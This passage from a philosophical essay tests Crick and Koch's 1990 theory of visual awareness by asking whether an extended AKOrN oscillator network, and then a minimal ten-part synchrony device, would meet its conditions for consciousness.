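Fanaskov and Oseledets have already built something similar, in which the alignment of oscillators alters the connections of an associative memory. They compare these altered connections to "fast weights", which change while a network is in use. They also work out that *N* oscillators can reliably encode *N* − 1 numbers in their relative directions, so seven objects described by ten numbers each would need only 71 oscillators. But an associative memory settles into stored patterns, so it might turn a purple giraffe into an ordinary one. The fading connections avoid this because they record whatever has just synchronized.

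The last step is to let synchrony control what enters the memory. AKOrN's readout already measures how well units align, so the engineer only needs to set a threshold, say *R* = 0.9. The pair "red" and "square" has *R* = 1 and enters the memory, while the pair "red" and "circle" never synchronizes and is kept out. This builds into the machine a link for which there was no evidence in the brain in 1990.

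### Is the extended network conscious?

The network now meets every condition on the 1990 list. It binds new combinations of features by synchronizing units at 40 Hz, selects one object after another, and keeps a brief record of simple features and a longer one of bound objects. If those conditions are jointly sufficient, as Engel thought Crick and Koch were assuming, the network has working awareness of a red square and then of a green circle. Anyone who holds the theory in this form must accept this conclusion or name a further condition.

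The network can't talk, has no concept of itself and won't remember the square tomorrow, but Crick and Koch reject all three abilities as requirements for consciousness in their 1990 paper. They say that a language system isn't essential, and they treat self-consciousness as a special case. Some patients with brain damage wouldn't remember the square the next day either, yet they appear to be fully conscious in other respects.

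Such a network would still lack living neurons, and consciousness might depend on them. Crick and Koch thought it plausible that consciousness "in some sense requires neuronal activity", and they deliberately included neurons that don't produce spikes. But nothing in their account of attention, synchrony and memory depends on the parts being alive, so neurons would have to contribute something the theory doesn't mention. Without an explanation of what that is, the requirement excludes the network but doesn't help us understand why brains are conscious.

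The network might also lack a connection with planning. The 1990 paper says that psychological models suggest consciousness should have easy access to the higher levels of the motor system, where the brain plans actions, but it doesn't list this among the essential features of visual awareness. The requirement is reasonable but easy to satisfy, since the engineer can let the memory decide which object a robot arm reaches for. If competing groups of units then recruit plans and past associations, the network also begins to meet the conditions of the coalition theory.

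The engineer could treat the other theories in the same way. For Singer, the engineer could add a microphone and a sense of touch and make activity coherent across all the senses. For Llinás, a central oscillator could exchange signals with every part of the network. For Grossberg, the arrows could vary in length, and learned categories could send expectations back to the features. In each case, one could dispute whether the new part does what its counterpart in the brain does. Llinás's theory, for example, might require only something that plays the role of the thalamus, as a central oscillator could, or it might require the thalamus itself.

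Prinz's theory has a strange consequence because it requires only that working memory could take up a representation. A connection to the memory is therefore enough, even if nothing enters it. Two copies of the network could look at the same red square with identical oscillations, one connected to an empty memory and the other not. If the remaining conditions hold and apply to machines, the connected copy sees the square and the other sees nothing, although their activity at that moment is the same and they differ only in an unused connection. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on what a state can do may accept this, but it would be hard to believe about one's own experience.

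To decide whether the extended network is conscious, an experiment would need one of Chalmers's bridging principles, such as the rule that people are conscious of what they can report. The engineer could easily satisfy that rule by connecting the memory to a screen that displays the words "red square", but few people would think that the screen had made the network conscious. Reports are good evidence in human beings because nobody gave us the ability to report in order to pass the test, and because we already know from our own case that such reports can accompany experience.

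Crick and Koch end their paper by suggesting that consciousness seems so strange because the brain handles a great deal of information coherently at one moment, switches rapidly between objects, and keeps most of the information only briefly. People have no experience of machines with such complex, fast-changing and parallel activity. Once we can build such machines and understand their behavior in detail, they write, "much of the mystery of consciousness may disappear".

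Crick and Koch don't say that the machines would be conscious, though their remark is easy to read as predicting it. They might have thought that a machine could show how such activity works without having any experience, as a model of the heart can show how blood circulates without containing any blood. Yet if the machine had no experience, it is unclear why understanding it should remove the mystery of why we do. The remark therefore fits better with the view that a machine of the right kind would be conscious than with the suggestion that only neurons can produce consciousness.

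AKOrN is a small test of their optimism. Researchers can read the direction of every unit and the value of every coupling, which nobody can do for a brain. They don't fully understand these numbers, so the condition in the remark is only partly met. But it is hard to see how understanding any of them would let us determine whether there is something it is like to be the network.

### Ten parts

Nothing in the 1990 conditions sets a minimum size. This matters because a very small network could meet them.

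A network could consist of two oscillators, one connected to a sensor for red and the other to a detector for squares. When a red square appears, they synchronize, and when a red circle appears, only the first is active. If binding by synchrony suffices for consciousness wherever it occurs, this pair is aware of a red square. Crick and Koch can avoid that conclusion by pointing out that the pair has no attention or memory, but they then have to add those to synchrony as requirements for consciousness.

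The larger version has four oscillators, for "red", "green", "square" and "circle". Two more units compare how conspicuous the left and right halves of the scene are. The more conspicuous half drives the oscillators for a moment, and then the other half does. Four connections, one for each pairing of a colour with a shape, strengthen when their oscillators synchronize and then fade over several seconds. The device has ten parts, not counting the sensors. It binds features temporarily, attends to one object at a time and holds the bindings in memory. Taken literally, the 1990 theory implies that the device has working awareness of a red square.

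Most people will find this unbelievable. But Crick and Koch describe attention as a contest that the most conspicuous location wins, and they suggest temporary changes in synapses as a likely basis for working memory. The device does both on a tiny scale, since it chooses the more conspicuous of two halves and has a connection that fades. A defender could deny that these count as attention and memory, but would then have to say what else is required.

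The network would most likely still lack complexity. Crick and Koch thought that consciousness probably correlates to some extent with the complexity of a nervous system, and they stressed how rich in information visual awareness is. The ten-part device can represent just four kinds of object, so learning which one it has bound gives only log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information.

But the device could easily be given ten colours, ten shapes, ten directions of motion and ten sizes, which would raise the figure to about 13.3 bits. It would still work in the same way, and no particular addition seems likely to switch awareness on. Crick and Koch do not help to find a threshold, since they thought it unprofitable to argue about whether octopuses, fruit flies or nematode worms are conscious. If awareness instead grows gradually with complexity, the ten-part device may have a very small amount of it.

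A defender can also accept the result. Intuitions about tiny machines are poor evidence, since nobody has ever been able to check one. Perhaps the device has a faint, extremely simple awareness, with none of the thoughts, feelings or surroundings that make human experience familiar. Hunt and Schooler should find this easy to accept, because on their view its parts already had some experience. It is a larger step for someone who isn't a panpsychist, since experience would have to appear where there was none as soon as the tenth part was connected.

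Accepting the result is consistent, but it needs support. Chalmers's point about ranges applies most strongly here. The studies that linked synchrony with awareness recorded from cats, monkeys and people, whose brains all have arousal systems, control bodies and share many other features. Even a perfect correlation across them would not show which of the shared features mattered, and the ten-part device has almost none of those features.
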